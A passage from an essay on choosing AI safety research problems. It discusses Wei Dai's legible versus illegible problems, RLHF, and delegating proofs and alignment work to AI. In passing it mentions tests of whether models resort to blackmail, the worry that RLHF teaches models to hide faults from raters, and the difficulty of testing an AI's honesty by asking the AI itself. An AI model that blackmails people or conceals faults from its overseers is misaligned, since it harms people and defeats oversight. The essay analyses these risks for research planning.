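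These programmes fund mathematics, but a theorist who applies will probably have a better chance with a result about training or supervising AI systems than with another program like FairBot. By Krakovna's standard, the older agent puzzles are therefore now a gap in the research. Whether anyone should work on them depends on how reasonable the puzzles' assumptions still are.

### Problems that leaders can't see

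Marginal value can turn negative in a way that Dewey's assessment didn't consider. In November 2025, Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* divided problems by whether company leaders and policymakers understand them. These decision-makers probably won't release an AI while a *legible* problem appears unsolved, but they may release one despite an *illegible* problem, because it is obscure, hard to understand or easy to overlook.

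Wei Dai argued that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for reducing existential risk, because solving them early leaves less time for everything else. A similar objection applies to commercially useful safety work. Suppose a legible problem will hold up an AI's release for five years, and each year there is a 10% chance that someone solves an illegible one. The chance of solving the illegible problem before the release is about 41%. If researchers solve the legible problem two years early, that chance falls to 27%.

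He concluded that it is usually best to make an illegible problem legible. This is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then have a reason to wait. A solution to a problem that nobody else understands may never be used in a real AI. Once people understand the problem, the researchers who worked on it should consider moving to another, even if they have become the leading experts.

Anthropic seems to have had a similar aim when it tested whether its models would resort to blackmail. Simon Willison (2026) quotes a member of its alignment team, who said the point was to have results to describe to policymakers that were "visceral enough to land with people". The agent puzzles may have a similar use, as the shutdown problem does for people who think they could just unplug an AI. For this purpose a puzzle has to be clear, and the danger behind it has to be real, because a clear puzzle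 about an imaginary danger would mislead policymakers.

The weakest point in Wei Dai's argument is the assumption that leaders will hold up a release over safety problems. One commenter noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". In reply to a similar objection, Wei Dai said the argument could be restricted to problems that are likely to hold up a release. The logic then holds, but the argument counts against much less safety work.

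For example, Wei Dai was uneasy that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. A commenter answered that Anthropic was very unlikely to delay an AI because of a mediocre *model spec*, the document describing how its models should behave, so if Carlsmith stayed away, the AI would arrive just as soon but with a worse spec. On the restricted version of the argument, Carlsmith's work on the spec does no harm.

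The same commenter thought the best time to work on a danger is shortly before AI systems become capable of it. By then researchers can demonstrate the danger in experiments, which makes it easier to solve and easier for leaders to understand. Wei Dai had compared problems that were equally tractable, but in practice the legible ones are often more tractable too. Wei Dai's advice could therefore move people away from a problem just as they were about to make progress on it.

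Work on legible problems can also help researchers solve illegible ones. According to Wei Dai, Christiano defended RLHF on these grounds, expecting researchers to learn from aligning current models how to align much more capable ones. Wei Dai accepted that this could happen, but wanted Christiano to consider whether there were even less legible problems, which would be safer and more valuable to work on.

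John Wentworth agreed with much of the conclusion but distrusted any argument that people shouldn't do something good because others will respond badly. He was more worried that people often solve legible problems in ways that make illegible ones worse, and his main example was RLHF. A model that learns to please its raters may also learn to hide faults they would dislike. If so, RLHF does harm even if it doesn't bring AGI closer.

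To an outsider, a problem that is important but illegible looks much like one that people ignore because it doesn't matter. Several readers asked Wei Dai for examples of illegible problems. He had left them out because he expected most people to dismiss any he named, but he later published a list of problems he had tried to make more legible over the years. He thought some had become clearer to others, but that many important groups still didn't understand the rest. His critics would need to know what proportion of the problems that once seemed obscure later proved serious. The shutdown problem did, but one example isn't enough to estimate the proportion.

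### When AI can do the research

The calculation so far compares only people, but a theorist now also has to consider whether an AI will solve the problem later. In 2017, a reader suggested to Dewey that an AI that had learned to reason from humans might make much more progress on HRAD than MIRI could. In the same discussion, Christiano described a chain in which a person spends an hour on a task and trains an AI to do it in milliseconds. That AI then spends an hour on a harder task and trains its successor to do it just as quickly.

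If this works, $u$ should be lower for any problem that an AI could solve before anyone needs the answer. Suppose a proof would take ten people a year today, but in three years one person with an AI could produce it in a month. Starting now makes sense if developers will need the result within three years, or if what people learn from the work will help them judge what the AI produces. Otherwise the ten people should work on something that can't wait.

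Proofs are among the easier parts of research to delegate to AI, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line even if its author is untrustworthy. But this doesn't establish that the theorem is about the right thing. An AI might quickly find an agent that meets every condition in a definition of correctability. If the definition omits the requirement that the agent make the machines it builds obedient too, the agent would still be dangerous despite the valid proof. As proofs become easier to produce, the scarce skill in theoretical research will be writing and criticising definitions, which is what MIRI's researchers meant by deconfusion.

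When AI makes proofs easier to produce, it also makes it easier for researchers to drift into questions that matter little to safety. A mathematician can spend a career on a peripheral question about proof systems, and a thousand copies of an AI could produce a career's worth of such results in a week. Researchers who pick topics by the number of theorems they yield would make even worse choices with this help.

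Some problems are poor choices to delegate to an AI even if it could solve them, as Soares and Fallenstein recognised in 2014. A company that doesn't know whether its AI is honest can't find out just by asking the AI to design the test. The AI can suggest tests, but people, or another system they have separate reasons to trust, have to decide whether passing is evidence of honesty.

In the discussion of legibility, one commenter thought people could leave many philosophical problems to aligned AIs, because these problems matter only once AI is extremely capable. Another suggested that the problems could wait as long as the first AGI accepted correction. Wei Dai worried that whoever controlled the AGI while moral questions remained unsolved might correct it in the wrong direction. Delegating the philosophy therefore makes it more urgent to decide who may give the AI instructions.

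Ngo goes further and doubts that people should build automated alignment researchers at all. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes his list of current strategies that seem likely to repeat past mistakes. The list includes "alignment research" that closely resembles research aimed at making AI as capable as possible, with building automated alignment researchers as a special case. An AI that can plan experiments, write code and interpret results for a safety team can do the same for the team that trains the next model, so $B$ in the formula has to include the harm from that use.

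A company that already has such an AI faces the narrower choice of how much of the AI's time to spend on safety. If the AI makes all research ten times faster and the company divides effort as before, safety work stays proportionally as far behind other work, and people have less time to notice mistakes. To gain from automation, the company would have to give safety a larger share of effort than today and keep enough people free to read what the AI finds.
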